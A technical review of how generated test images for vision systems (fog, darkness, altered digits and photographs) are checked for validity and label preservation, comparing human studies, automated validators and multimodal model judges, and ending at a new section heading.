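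A safety engineer has a different purpose, because real cameras meet fog, low sun and unlit roads, and the vehicle still has to respond. In *CV-HAZOP*, a hazard checklist for computer vision, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues observe that "robustness" is mostly a statistical notion in computer vision, while in safety engineering it concerns the safe handling of abnormal situations and inputs. Programmers test a square-root function with a negative number to check that it raises an exception. On this view, the blank frame likewise belongs in the test set, with the expected output changed from "pedestrian" to something like "cannot tell".

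The checklist often calls for such frames. It applies hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), a method that began in the chemical industry. Analysts divide a system into parts, list the parameters of each part, and combine every parameter with a fixed set of guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "other than". They then ask what each combination could mean and what harm could follow. Zendel and colleagues treat vision as a flow of information, in which light leaves a source, crosses a medium such as air, meets objects, and passes through the camera's optics and electronics to the algorithm. They define a hazard as anything that causes a loss of information along the way.

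The guide words lead to images with nothing visible in them. "No" is defined as "No information can be derived", and the example is a surface that reflects no light. The example for "in front of / behind" is one object that completely occludes another. The medium's parameters include its transparency and the particles in it, so "less" transparency or "more" particles in effect means more fog, and the method sets no limit on how much.

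Each entry in the checklist gives a meaning, its consequences and the resulting hazard. For the camera's exposure, for example, "less" means a shorter exposure time than expected, so the sensor captures less light and underexposure spoils details that the algorithm needs. Zendel and colleagues say that when a data set contains no example of a hazard, the entry serves as an informal specification for a new test case. The same paper describes validation as comparing an algorithm's output with the expected result, but the checklist has no column for the correct output, so the tester must find it.

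Sources differ on how long the checklist is. Zendel and colleagues combined 52 parameters with 17 guide words, which makes 884 combinations, but they ended with 947 entries because one combination can have several meanings. This total is reliable for the original list, since the entries they sorted for one application (289 relevant, 552 not applicable, 106 undecidable) add up to it. A short article in the magazine ERCIM News by Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger gives "over 900". But *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022), which uses the checklist to decide which image alterations matter for safety, counts 1,470 entries and keeps 954 after dropping those unrelated to images. The most likely explanation is that the list grew, because Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger describe the catalogue as open and invite others to extend it. If so, 947 and 954 are close only by coincidence,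 since the first counts the whole early list and the second counts a selection from a longer one.

To try out the checklist, Zendel and colleagues had to choose an oracle. They marked hazardous areas in three public data sets for stereo vision, the estimation of depth from two camera views. Six algorithms had error rates between 1.05 and 2.23 times as high in these areas as over the whole image. On KITTI, the data set of road scenes, the reference depths come from a laser scanner. Reflections, occlusions and very dark materials cause problems for both the scanner and the cameras. The scanner supplied a reference depth for 45.7% of pixels overall but only 37.4% in the marked areas, so the correct answer tended to be missing where depth was hard to estimate. The evaluation counted a missing depth from an algorithm as an error, just like a wrong one, so an algorithm got no credit for leaving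 out depths that were uncertain.

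## How often are generated images invalid or wrongly labelled?

People can check whether a seed image's label still fits the generated image. Riccio and Tonella showed paid volunteers generated images of digits and pizzas, which are much simpler than a foggy street, and asked what each image showed. They counted images that nobody could recognise separately from images that had turned into something else. A generator can produce few of one kind and many of the other.

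### What 220 people saw

Riccio and Tonella ran five test generators. DeepXplore and DLFuzz alter pixels directly. DeepXplore can apply its "light" operation or cover parts of the image, and DLFuzz adds noise. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations use a generative model, a neural network that has learned to turn a short list of numbers (a latent vector) into an image resembling its training data. Sinvad changes a number in that list, and Feature Perturbations disturbs the model's early layers. DeepJanus moves the points that control the outlines of its redrawn digits.

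The experiments used three data sets, each with a pre-trained classifier to test. MNIST contains small grey images of handwritten digits, SVHN contains house numbers cropped from photographs, and ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 classes. Each generator produced 100 images for each digit set and 20 for ImageNet, except DeepJanus, which was not run on ImageNet because it has no outline model for photographs. The seed label was always "5" for the digits and "pizza" for ImageNet. The generators reported every image as a failure, meaning that the classifier no longer gave the seed's label.

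The judges were 220 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, all with approval rates above 95%. Two workers judged each image. For digits, they chose among the ten digits and an option such as "not a house number". For ImageNet, they chose among the expected class, the class the classifier had predicted, "another real-world object" and "no real-world objects". Each survey included an image with an obvious answer as an attention check, and Riccio and Tonella accepted answers only from workers who got it right. They discarded any image that only one of its two judges considered valid.

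The table gives the results in percent. "Valid" is the share of agreed images that both judges placed in the task's domain, and "kept" is the share of valid images that still had the seed's label.

| Generator | MNIST valid | MNIST kept | SVHN valid | SVHN kept | ImageNet valid | ImageNet kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81 | 92 | 77 | 79 | 90 | 94 |
| DLFuzz | 100 | 99 | 96 | 50 | 100 | 95 |
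| Sinvad | 100 | 58 | 90 | 9 | 60 | 83 |
| Feature Perturbations | 99 | 54 | 81 | 46 | 100 | 100 |
| DeepJanus | 100 | 93 | 61 | 9 | – | – |

Almost all the handwritten digits were valid, but for both Sinvad and Feature Perturbations, more than 40% of the valid images made from 5s no longer showed a 5. On house numbers, an average of only 38% of valid images kept their label. Sinvad had the widest gap between validity and label preservation, with 90% of its house numbers valid but only 9% of those still showing a 5. The judges agreed on 74 of its 100 images and called 67 of those valid, so the 9% amounts to six images. A tester who assumed the labels were unchanged would have counted all 67 as classifier mistakes, but the judges confirmed only six.

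The paper's counts allow the same calculation for all 500 house-number images. The judges disagreed about 134 images, called 70 invalid and called 296 valid. About 114 of the valid images had kept their label, so the judges confirmed fewer than a quarter of the reported failures.

### Why a search for failures changes the label

These generators search for an image on which the classifier stops giving the expected answer, rather than altering images at random. The easiest way to find one may be to change what the image shows.

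Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, spell out a typical search. It scores each candidate image *x* by

$$\text{fitness}(x) = \sigma_{\text{expected}}(x) - \max_{i \neq \text{expected}} \sigma_i(x)$$

where $\sigma_i(x)$ is the classifier's confidence that the image belongs to class *i*. The search starts from an image that the classifier gets right, so the score is positive. It makes 25 slightly different versions of the latent vector, keeps the ten with the lowest scores, recombines and disturbs them, and repeats. If the best score has stopped moving, it doubles the size of the disturbance. It stops as soon as a score falls below zero, because the classifier then prefers another class.

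The score falls if the classifier misclassifies a 5, but also if the 5 is gradually becoming a 6 and the classifier correctly responds to the change. The formula does not distinguish these cases. As a safeguard, the search keeps every number in the latent vector within the range seen when the generative model was trained. This helps the result look like a digit, but does not help it remain the same digit.

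Selecting only the failures would have a similar effect even without a search. Suppose a generator makes 10,000 variants of a 5 and 95% of them still show a 5. A classifier that misreads 1% of digits fails on 95 of those 9,500. It reads nearly all of the other 500 correctly, as a 6 or a 3, but each counts as a failure because the expected label is still 5. Only 16% of the roughly 590 recorded failures are then mistakes by the classifier. If the classifier misread 10% of digits, about two-thirds of the failures would be genuine. A more accurate classifier therefore produces a list with a smaller share of genuine failures. Riccio and Tonella cite a consistent result from an earlier experiment of their own, in which failure-inducing images were more likely to be invalid when the network under test was a good one.

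*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* compares how often judges found the original class in images from three generators. The rate was 29% for Mimicry, which blends the original image's latent vector with one from the classifier's second-choice class and so comes close to changing the label on purpose. It was 79% for HyNeA, the paper's own method, which penalises every departure from the original pixels. GIFTbench scored 46%, but on only two of the ten classes. The evidence is thin, because it rests on 20 usable survey responses and agreement among the judges was only fair (0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

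The share of generated images that keep their labels can be much higher when the method does not use the classifier's answers to search for test images. *DILLEMA* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to propose changes to an image's description that should not change the label, such as a different colour of bird, and then generates a new image that follows the edges of the old one. Human evaluators found that more than 99.7% of the altered ImageNet images had kept their labels.

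### Weak points in the design

The ImageNet samples in Riccio and Tonella's study are too small to rank the generators. Feature Perturbations scored 100% on 20 images, but a generator that fails on 14% of its images would also score 100% on 20 images about one time in twenty. For Sinvad, the judges agreed on only ten images and called six of them valid, so the 83% in the table is five of those six.

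Each data set also had only one target class, so the results could not show how much the class matters. Maryam and colleagues later tested two ImageNet classes. With the same diffusion model and the smaller of their two disturbance sizes, 93% of the valid pizza images still showed a pizza, but only 49% of the valid teddy bear images still showed a teddy bear.

Discarding disputed images is harder to defend. It removed between 24% and 32% of each generator's house numbers. An image that one person can read and another can't is probably near the limit of legibility, and a tester who adds fog in steps needs to know where that limit is. The main result for Sinvad would still hold, because even if all 26 of its disputed house numbers were legible 5s, only 34% of its valid images would have kept their label, up from 9%. Smaller differences between the tools might not hold.

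DLFuzz's noise is supposed to be imperceptible, yet people still saw a 5 in only half of its valid house numbers. Riccio and Tonella warn that small changes can add up when a tool limits each step but not the total, which may explain this result. But people may also misread the original SVHN images, which are only 32 pixels wide and sometimes include a neighbouring digit. The surveys, as the paper describes them, had no sample of unaltered house numbers to show how often that happens, so some of the lost labels may be due to the photographs rather than the generators.

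The answer options could push the results the other way. An ImageNet judge saw the word "pizza" among four choices, and someone who can make out only a reddish disc may choose it because it is listed. The HyNeA survey gave a stronger hint by naming the class and asking whether an instance of it was present, though people could answer "unsure". Asking people to name what they see, without a hint, would be a stricter test of whether the image shows enough to identify the object.

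### Results by type of generative model

Maryam and colleagues ran the same search with three kinds of generative model. A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns to compress images into latent vectors and rebuild them. A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns to produce images that a second network, trained to tell real images from artificial ones, classifies as real. A diffusion model learns to turn noise into an image step by step, here guided by a text prompt. The tasks were MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles) and the two ImageNet classes. Each model started with 100 seeds per task, but the search used only those that the classifier classified correctly.

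The 364 participants worked in pairs under much the same rules as in the earlier study, but with more wrong answer options for ImageNet. The table gives results for the larger disturbance size. The first number in each cell is the percentage of failing images judged valid, and the second is the percentage of those valid images that kept their label.

| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
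| MNIST | 74 / 49 | 70 / 63 | 40 / 34 |
| SVHN | 39 / 31 | 36 / 50 | 23 / 18 |
| CIFAR-10 | 31 / 33 | 32 / 23 | 62 / 69 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 100 / 64 | 84 / 32 | 94 / 56 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 80 / 75 | 87 / 51 | 100 / 86 |

The diffusion model did best on CIFAR-10 and worst on both digit sets. Maryam and colleagues suggest that small, plain images contain too little information for it. The VAE's good ImageNet scores are based on few images, because the classifier initially recognised only 14 of the VAE's 100 teddy bears and 25 of its 100 pizzas. According to the paper's text, the diffusion model preserved up to 32 times as many labels as the GAN on CIFAR-10, but the paper's table shows 37 images for the diffusion model and 5 for the GAN, or about seven times as many.

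The validity percentages from Maryam and colleagues are much lower than those from Riccio and Tonella, partly because the two studies treat disputed images differently. Riccio and Tonella leave them out of the calculation. Maryam and colleagues divide by all the failing images, so each disputed image lowers the percentage. The two columns of percentages therefore cannot be compared directly.

Across all tasks and both disturbance sizes, the searches reported 1,819 failures, and the judges confirmed 634 of them (35%) as valid images with the right label. The share was 41% for diffusion models, 33% for VAEs and 29% for GANs. These totals depend on the mix of tasks, but testers would need to check the reported failures for all three types of model.

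Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that larger disturbances did more harm. In their table, the diffusion model kept the label in 15 of 26 valid house-number images with the smaller disturbance but only 4 of 22 with the larger one. On CIFAR-10, it did slightly better with the larger disturbance.

Truncation, a setting that keeps latent vectors closer to typical ones, seems to raise the share of acceptable images. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, the two assessors accepted 11 of 25 MNIST failures (44%) without truncation. The share peaked at 80% with truncation, and the search also needed fewer seeds for each accepted image. Because the 44% comes from only 25 images, the true rate could easily be 30% or 60%, although one would expect truncation to improve it.

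### Driving scenes

An altered street image is harder to judge than a digit because it has many labels. The clearest evidence from human judges covers only one of them, the course of the road. In *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024) altered images from a driving simulator in three ways. Instruction editing changes the whole image according to a written command. Inpainting repaints everything except the road. The third method inpaints and then refines the whole image, which can move the road.

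After two control questions were used to exclude careless answers, 35 judges remained, 10 from Mechanical Turk and 25 personal contacts. They compared 108 pairs of images, each an original and its altered version, and said whether the road had the same shape and turned the same way. Baresi and colleagues accepted a verdict when at least two-thirds agreed, which happened for 87 pairs. The judges found the road the same in 64 of these and different in 23.

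The researchers used a program to compare the road area in the two images, and deliberately chose 54 pairs that it had passed and 54 that it had rejected, so the result does not mean that diffusion models spoil a quarter of road images. Among the pairs with a verdict, people saw a different road in 3 of the 51 that the program had passed and in 20 of the 36 that it had rejected. The program rejected about 48% of all instruction-edited images. If the judges' verdicts apply equally to all three methods, about 30% of unfiltered instruction-edited images show a different road. Inpainting should change the road far less often, since it leaves the road's pixels alone, and the program rejected fewer than 1% of its images.

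The program had rejected 18 of the 21 disputed pairs. This somewhat supports the suspicion that studies remove doubtful images when they drop disputed ones.

These judges answered a question about geometry, not visibility. Baresi and colleagues excluded snow and rain because a slippery road may call for different driving, but they kept fog, smoke and dust storms as conditions that preserve the label. The judges also saw the original image beside the altered one. Someone who has just seen a left-hand bend can recognise a trace of it in thick haze that would mean nothing to someone who saw only the hazy image. A test of whether the label is still correct should show the altered image first, by itself.

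Other studies of altered driving scenes don't check the labels. For *AutoMT* (2025), a system that generates driving tests with language models, people rated 118 altered cases and placed 64.5% of them above "neutral" for consistency. One rater marked a case down because pedestrians rarely appear in such a place, but that doesn't make the pedestrian's label wrong. In the HyNeA study, people assessed only the ImageNet classes, not the driving images.

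*Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to the foggy street example. The researchers added fog, rain, snow and night to 40 clear-day photographs taken from cars, but they used three vision-language models (AI systems that take both images and text) as judges and left validation against human studies to future work. They instructed the models to accept the loss of anything the weather would naturally obscure, such as distant objects in fog, so an accepted image may have lost a car or a pedestrian that the original photograph's labels still list.

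### Correcting a failure rate

A tester who can't afford to have people check every image can check a sample. Suppose a test on 1,000 generated images reports 300 failures. The tester picks 100 of the 300 at random and shows them to people, who find 40 where the expected label was not owed, because the image was unrecognisable or showed something else. The estimated share of genuine failures is 60%, or about 180 of the 300. With *F* reported failures, *n* of them audited and a share $\hat p$ found genuine, an approximate 95% interval is

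$$F\left(\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}}\right) = 300 \times (0.60 \pm 0.096)$$

which gives roughly 150 to 210. The true interval is a little narrower, about 156 to 204, because the audit covered a third of the whole list.

The tester can't know the failure rate without checking whether the 700 passed images were fair questions, and none of them have been checked. Dividing the 180 failures by all 1,000 images gives 18%, but that total includes the 120 images that the audit threw out as unfair questions. Removing them gives 180 out of 880, or 20%, which is correct only if all 700 passed images were fair questions.

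Passed images can be bad in the same ways. A classifier may go on answering "5" after the digit has become a clear 6, and the test records a pass where there was a mistake. A detector may report a pedestrian in a patch of blank grey because pedestrians usually stand at that spot, and the old label rewards it for a guess. Suppose the tester also audits 100 of the 700 passes and finds 10 where the label was not owed. About 630 fair passes remain, and the failure rate becomes

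$$\frac{180}{180 + 630} \approx 22\%$$

with a 95% interval of roughly 19% to 25%. The raw rate was 30%.

Auditing only the failures also distorts comparisons between two networks. Each network fails on different images, so each gets a different set of exclusions, and the two final scores come from different sets of images. Testers can avoid this by deciding which images are fair without regard to either network's answers, then scoring both networks on the same images. The people judging the images should not know the networks' answers either. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, assessors saw the images without the classifier's outputs or any trace of how the images were made.

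If people agree that an image now shows something else, the tester can relabel it and score the network again instead of discarding the image. Some of the 120 rejected failures would then become passes because the network had classified the changed digit correctly. Others would remain failures because its answer matched neither the old label nor the new one.

Disputed images need their own line in the results. Suppose the 60% came from an audit in which two judges confirmed 45 failures, rejected 30 and split on 25, and the tester dropped the split images. Riccio and Tonella lost about the same proportion on house numbers. The estimate would still be 180 genuine failures, but the number would be 135 if the split images were all unfair and 210 if they were all fair. These figures don't allow for sampling error. Auditing more images would not narrow that range, but using more judges per image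 might.

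## Can software decide which images are valid?

People can check a sample of generated images, but not all of them when a generator produces 70,000, as Tian and colleagues' did. Testers therefore use automated validators, programs that accept or reject each image in place of a person. Most validators check only input validity, so even a perfect one would accept a 5 that has turned into a clear 6. Such a validator would have removed only seven of the 68 false failures that Riccio and Tonella's judges found among Sinvad's house numbers.

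### Validators that measure familiarity

Many validators assume that a valid image resembles the training data of the network under test. Two of them, DAIV and SelfOracle, use a variational autoencoder (VAE), which accurately rebuilds images similar to its own training data but rebuilds unfamiliar ones poorly. The difference between an image and its rebuilt version is called the reconstruction error.

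DAIV (Distribution-Aware Input Validation) works in three steps:

1. The tester trains a VAE on the classifier's own training data. For each pixel this VAE outputs a mean and a variance, which DAIV combines into a fidelity score that rises as the rebuilding improves.
2. The tester computes the score for ordinary images and for an anomaly set, a collection of images from outside the task. DAIV tries many cut-offs and keeps the one that best separates the two groups.
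3. DAIV rejects any generated image that scores below the cut-off.

The cut-off depends heavily on the anomaly set. Riccio and Tonella used pictures of clothing as anomalies for the handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 photographs for the house numbers, and celebrity faces for ImageNet.

SelfOracle needs no anomaly set. It fits a Gamma distribution, a curve with a long right-hand tail, to the reconstruction errors of the training images. The tester picks an acceptable rate of false alarms ε, and the cut-off τ is the error that leaves that share of the curve to its right:

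$$\int_{\tau}^{\infty} \text{Gamma}(e;\, k, \theta)\, de = \varepsilon$$

Here *e* is the reconstruction error, and *k* and θ are the shape and scale of the fitted curve. Riccio and Tonella set ε to 0.01%. If the fitted shape were 4, this would put the cut-off at about four times the average error, while an ε of 1% would put it at about 2.5 times.

DeepSVDD (Deep Support Vector Data Description) measures distance instead of rebuilding the image. A neural network φ turns each image into a list of numbers called features. Training pulls the features of ordinary images towards a centre *c* and encloses them in a sphere of radius *R*. The validator accepts an image *x* if

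$$\lVert \varphi(x) - c \rVert \le R$$

The standard setting allows up to 10% of the training images to lie outside the sphere, so DeepSVDD will reject some perfectly ordinary images.

### How well familiarity matches human judgement

Riccio and Tonella compared the verdicts of two validators, DAIV and SelfOracle, with those of paired crowd workers and reported 78% agreement on average across three data sets. Both validators agreed with the workers on 87% of the ImageNet images, but SelfOracle agreed more often than DAIV on the handwritten digits (83% against 67%) and the house numbers (76% against 70%).

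SelfOracle and DAIV both matched the human judges less often than a program that accepted every image would have. The judges agreed on 914 images and accepted 819 of them, so such a program would have matched them 90% of the time. On the same images, SelfOracle matched them 81% of the time and DAIV 70%.

A validator is meant to find the invalid images, and there were 95 of these. SelfOracle rejected 29 of them, all house numbers that DeepJanus had redrawn in black and white. However, it rejected 75 of the 76 redrawn house numbers, including 46 that people could read, and it missed all 65 invalid images from other sources. DAIV caught 40 of the 95 invalid images, but 30 of those were redrawn house numbers, and it rejected all 76 images of that kind.

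The handwritten digits show how a validator can reject a good image. In the original data every digit sits on a pure black background. DLFuzz's noise covers the whole image, so the background is no longer quite black. People agreed on 99 of the DLFuzz digits and accepted all of them. SelfOracle also accepted all 99, but DAIV rejected 59. Of the 75 legible digits made by DeepXplore, SelfOracle rejected 60 and DAIV rejected 65.

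The validators made the opposite error on Sinvad's ImageNet images. Both accepted every ImageNet image, but people rejected four of the ten Sinvad images on which they agreed. Riccio and Tonella describe one of the four as an incoherent patch of disparate elements. Its parts have textures and edges like those in real photographs, and a VAE trained on ImageNet's varied images can rebuild such parts well whether or not they form an object.

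Of these examples, the DeepXplore digits are the most similar to images obscured by fog or darkness. People could not recognise 18 of them, and both validators accepted all 18 while rejecting most of the legible ones. Part of the reason may be that a nearly uniform image, which DeepXplore's "light" operation can produce, has little detail for a VAE to reconstruct incorrectly. If so, the validators could also accept a street image that is too dark to make out.

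### Language models and classifiers trained on human verdicts

A validator can also work from a written definition. The tester gives a vision-language model the image and a description of what counts as valid for the task. The model outputs "valid" or "invalid", and a script converts this into a decision. This method needs no training data, and the tester can change the definition by editing a sentence.

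Another option is to train a classifier on people's verdicts. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues built such a validator in *DEEPNAQQAL* (2026) and compared it with six others. They reused Riccio and Tonella's images of digits and house numbers, along with the human verdicts on them, and made a larger set of 480 ImageNet images, which 96 people judged.

DeepNaqqal starts from VGG16, a network already trained to classify ImageNet photographs. The researchers replaced its output layer with one that classifies images as valid or invalid, and trained only the new layers. They used 70% of the images for training and 30% for testing, with the same mix of verdicts and generators in each part. Invalid images are scarce, so the program makes slightly cropped, rotated or recoloured copies until each combination of verdict and generator reaches a minimum number. It keeps a copy only if the classifier under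 test still misclassifies it. The program gives each copy the human verdict on the original, assuming that the change did not affect validity. Test generators make the same kind of assumption about labels.

The language models were the open-source LLaVA and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.1. They received a separate definition of validity for each data set but no example images, because in early trials they just repeated the examples' labels. The table gives the percentage of test images on which each validator agreed with people, averaged over seven runs. The last row is calculated from Riccio and Tonella's counts.

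| Validator | Handwritten digits | House numbers | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepNaqqal | 98.0 | 85.9 | 96.1 |
| SelfOracle | 83.4 | 75.9 | 93.9 |
| DeepSVDD | 82.6 | 79.2 | 68.4 |
| DAIV | 67.7 | 70.1 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 78.2 | 75.2 | 92.2 |
| GPT-4o | 77.7 | 68.2 | 89.6 |
| LLaVA | 66.7 | 61.0 | 86.7 |
| Accepting every image | 96 | 81 | – |

DeepNaqqal scored highest on all three data sets. The other six methods did worse on both digit sets than a program that accepts every image, and DeepNaqqal beat that program by only two points on handwritten digits and five on house numbers. On ImageNet, it led DAIV by only 1.4 points. The paper's text gives DeepNaqqal's lead over DeepSVDD on house numbers as 0.8%, but the table shows 6.7 percentage points.

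DeepSVDD did poorly on ImageNet because it fits a single sphere around the valid images. Photographs from 1,000 classes with varied backgrounds form many clusters, so one sphere either excludes valid images or includes invalid ones.

The language models' agreement with people varied widely from one generator to another. GPT-5.1 agreed with people on only 26% of the DLFuzz digits, although people had accepted every one. On the DeepXplore digits it reached 85%, compared with 11% for DAIV and 16% for SelfOracle. LLaVA agreed with people on 96% of the DLFuzz digits but only 32% of the Feature Perturbations digits. One possible reason is that the prompt asked about plausible members of the domain, which may have led a model to judge realism instead of validity and reject noisy digits even if it could read them. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

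### New generators and fewer labels

A validator trained on human verdicts is most useful if it also works on generators it was not trained on. Maryam and colleagues tested this by leaving one generator out of the training data and using its images as the test. DeepNaqqal averaged 96.0% on handwritten digits, 81.9% on house numbers and 92.9% on ImageNet, where DAIV did slightly better with 93.9%. Accepting every image would have given 95.9% on the handwritten digits and 80.9% on the house numbers, so DeepNaqqal had almost no advantage on those two datasets.

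DeepNaqqal's agreement with people depends heavily on its training data. When it trained on some of the house numbers redrawn by DeepJanus, it agreed with people on 94% of the others. Agreement fell to 74% when it trained only on images from the other four generators. Accepting every image would have given 61%, so DeepNaqqal had still learned something general about legibility.

The handwritten digits can't show whether software can decide which images are valid, because 18 of the 19 invalid ones came from DeepXplore. When Maryam and colleagues left DeepXplore's digits out of the training data, DeepNaqqal had one invalid digit to learn from, plus altered copies of it. It scored 84% on the DeepXplore digits, while accepting all of them as valid would have scored 81%.

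The researchers also reduced the training set in steps. With a tenth of it, agreement fell by 1.4 points on handwritten digits, 3.3 on house numbers and 2.8 on ImageNet, and they conclude that the method needs few labels. But a tenth of the handwritten-digit set is about 33 images, of which only one or two would be invalid. A validator that labelled almost every image valid would also score about 96%, so the small drop is weak evidence. Separate figures for the share of invalid images caught and the share of valid images wrongly rejected would be more informative.

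### Leaving the doubtful images to a person

Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025), in *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, divide the work of checking images between software and people. Their validator, HiL-TV, calculates 13 measures of how similar each altered image is to its original, some from the pixels and some from the features of a trained network. It gives these measures to a simple classifier such as a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

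The tester first labels a small share of the pairs by hand, and the classifier trains on them. It then classifies the remaining pairs and keeps each result that reaches a chosen level of confidence. When no confident results are left, a person labels a random batch of the undecided pairs and the classifier retrains. This repeats until every pair is classified. The method is a form of active learning, in which a person labels the cases that are hard for the software.

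Ghobari and colleagues worked with SmartInside AI, which looks for defects in power equipment. The company had 847 photographs of equipment on utility poles in South Korea and wanted to test its software for Canadian weather. An image-editing model added rain, fog and snow at three strengths each, which made 7,623 images. Two trained labellers looked for missing structures, heavy distortion and invented objects, and the researchers dropped the roughly 13% on which they disagreed. Company experts then checked that any defect in the original, such as a cracked insulator, was still there and that no new one had appeared. This left 6,493 images, of which 54% were valid. The other data set came from the 2022 paper *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* and had 1,574 pairs of small photographs with altered brightness, contrast, frost or compression, of which 81% were valid.

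| Data set | Overall accuracy | Share labelled by a person |
|---|---|---|
| Power equipment | 96% | 19.5% |
| Power equipment | 99% | 43.0% |
| Small photographs | 96% | 48.8% |
| Small photographs | 99% | 82.1% |

The accuracy includes the images that the person labelled, which count as correct by definition, so all of the errors are among the images that the software judged. For the power equipment, a person would label about 1,270 images to reach 96% accuracy, and the software would be wrong on about 5% of the rest. For the small photographs, the same calculation gives about 8%.

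This is much stronger evidence than DeepNaqqal's results on digits, because nearly half of the power images were invalid. If a person had labelled 19.5% of the power images and the software had accepted all the rest, the overall accuracy would have been about 63%.

The 96% figure is still somewhat optimistic. Ghobari and colleagues ran 720 configurations on each data set and picked the best compromises, which a tester with new images can't do in advance. They also used the recorded labels in place of a person's judgments. Real annotators would make mistakes, probably more often on the hard cases that the software passes to them.

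### Why fog and darkness are a special problem

Clear-weather training data contains little or no fog and glare, so a validator that measures familiarity will tend to reject the images that the hazard checklist calls for. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) introduced SelfOracle to flag such unfamiliar images, as a warning that a self-driving car had met conditions it might not handle. The researchers added night, rain and snow to a driving simulator and used SelfOracle's reconstruction error to predict crashes and departures from the road. A high error on a foggy frame is a useful warning in a car, but a tester who uses the same score as a filter discards the frame.

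Baresi and colleagues measured this effect, though for a different purpose. They used a VAE to rank 52 driving conditions by distance from the training data. Sunny, summer and afternoon scenes were among the closest, and dust storms, night and forests were among the furthest. With instruction editing, the average reconstruction error was about three times as high for the unfamiliar conditions as for the familiar ones. The driving network DAVE-2 crashed or left the road in 5% of track sections under the familiar conditions and 82.5% under the unfamiliar ones. A filter based on reconstruction error would therefore remove many of the tests that find the most failures.

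Forests are on that list even though a forest hides nothing on the road. Reconstruction error rises for both new scenery and lost visibility, and it can't separate thin fog, through which a person can still see the pedestrian, from thick fog that hides the pedestrian. Adding foggy photographs to the VAE's training data would lower the error on foggy images, but the validator might then accept thick fog too.

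Baresi and colleagues used a different validator, the program that compares only the road, to discard images. A segmentation network marks the road pixels in the original and the altered image, and the validator accepts the pair if the two road areas score at least 0.9 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. When the validator disagreed with people, it had usually rejected a road that they considered unchanged. It does not directly penalise unfamiliar scenery, but it can wrongly reject foggy images. The network may find no road because fog has hidden it or because the network copes badly with fog, and the validator rejects the image in both cases. In the second case the image is a good test, and the system under test may well have the same weakness.

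HiL-TV is the clearest case of a validator tested against human judgments on bad-weather images, because its power-equipment set consists entirely of images with rain, fog or snow. It largely avoids the familiarity problem because most of its 13 measures compare an image with its original. One exception is a VAE's reconstruction error, which had a correlation of only 0.02 with validity on the power-equipment images. A measure that compares the features of an image and its original reached 0.78. Ghobari and colleagues think the VAE did badly because they had not adapted its design to the data. That is plausible, but the VAE may have reconstructed all the rain, fog and snow images poorly, whether or not the equipment was visible.

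The result does not directly apply to roads. One editing model produced all the weather, and the accuracy figures combine all three kinds of weather and all three strengths. The labellers also rejected images for unnatural lighting or extreme colours, so some of the "invalid" images may have been legible. DeepNaqqal has only been tested on digits, house numbers and ImageNet images, none altered to show weather.

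### Multimodal models as judges of driving scenes

Some recent studies of driving images use multimodal models as judges. Ruck and colleagues used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge their altered weather images. Each model compared the original photograph with the altered one and accepted the altered one only if the weather looked convincing and the scene was otherwise intact. Claude accepted 76% of the images, GPT-4o 72% and Gemini 44%, so a tester would discard about a quarter of the images or more than half, depending on the judge. Chance-corrected agreement between pairs of models ranged from 0.37 to 0.69.

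The three models also judged real photographs taken in bad conditions, accepting 100% of those taken at night, 99% in fog, 93% in rain and 92% in snow. Gemini accepted the most real photographs and the fewest generated ones. Ruck and colleagues suggest that Gemini may detect artificial details that the others miss. But the results for real and generated images aren't directly comparable, because the models were shown each real photograph alone and asked only whether the weather looked right.

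As a second check, Ruck and colleagues measured how far the generated images lay from real bad-weather photographs in a learned feature space. The distances and the models' verdicts disagreed most about night images. Night images from every generator were 65 to 110 times as far from the reference photographs as real night photographs were, yet the models accepted 96% of those from the two best generators. Ruck and colleagues suspect that the distance depends mostly on overall colour and brightness. If the models' unchecked verdicts are right, a distance measure is unreliable for darkness even when the reference set shows real bad weather.

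One result suggests that such judges can detect lost visibility. They accepted only 18% of the night images from the generator Flux Kontext, and Ruck and colleagues attribute the low rate to darkening so heavy that it obscured the scene. However, the judges are instructed to excuse whatever the weather naturally hides, so they can accept such losses in fog.

Other studies use narrower checks. *M4World* (2026), a system that generates driving video, checks the weather by asking a model questions such as "Is this scene sunny? Answer yes or no." This shows whether the generator followed its instructions but not whether the image is still readable, since "yes" would be the correct answer to "Is this scene snowy?" even for a complete white-out.

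*LangDriveCTRL* (2025), which edits driving scenes from written commands, tested whether its results depended on which model judged them. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all rated its edits as matching the command about 80% of the time, against 40% to 46% for two older systems, but they disagreed on which older system was better. Agreement among models is reassuring when the gap is this large, but the models may share a mistake, as in differential testing.

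For the fogged street, it would be better to ask the model what it can see at the far kerb, without giving it the original image or any hint, as with human judges. The tester could then compare the answer with the seed's label. This could still go wrong, since a model may guess "pedestrian" from the setting or detect a faint outline that no person would notice. The tester would have to ask people the same question about the same images and count each kind of disagreement between them and the model separately at each strength of fog.

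## How strong may an alteration be before the old label stops applying?

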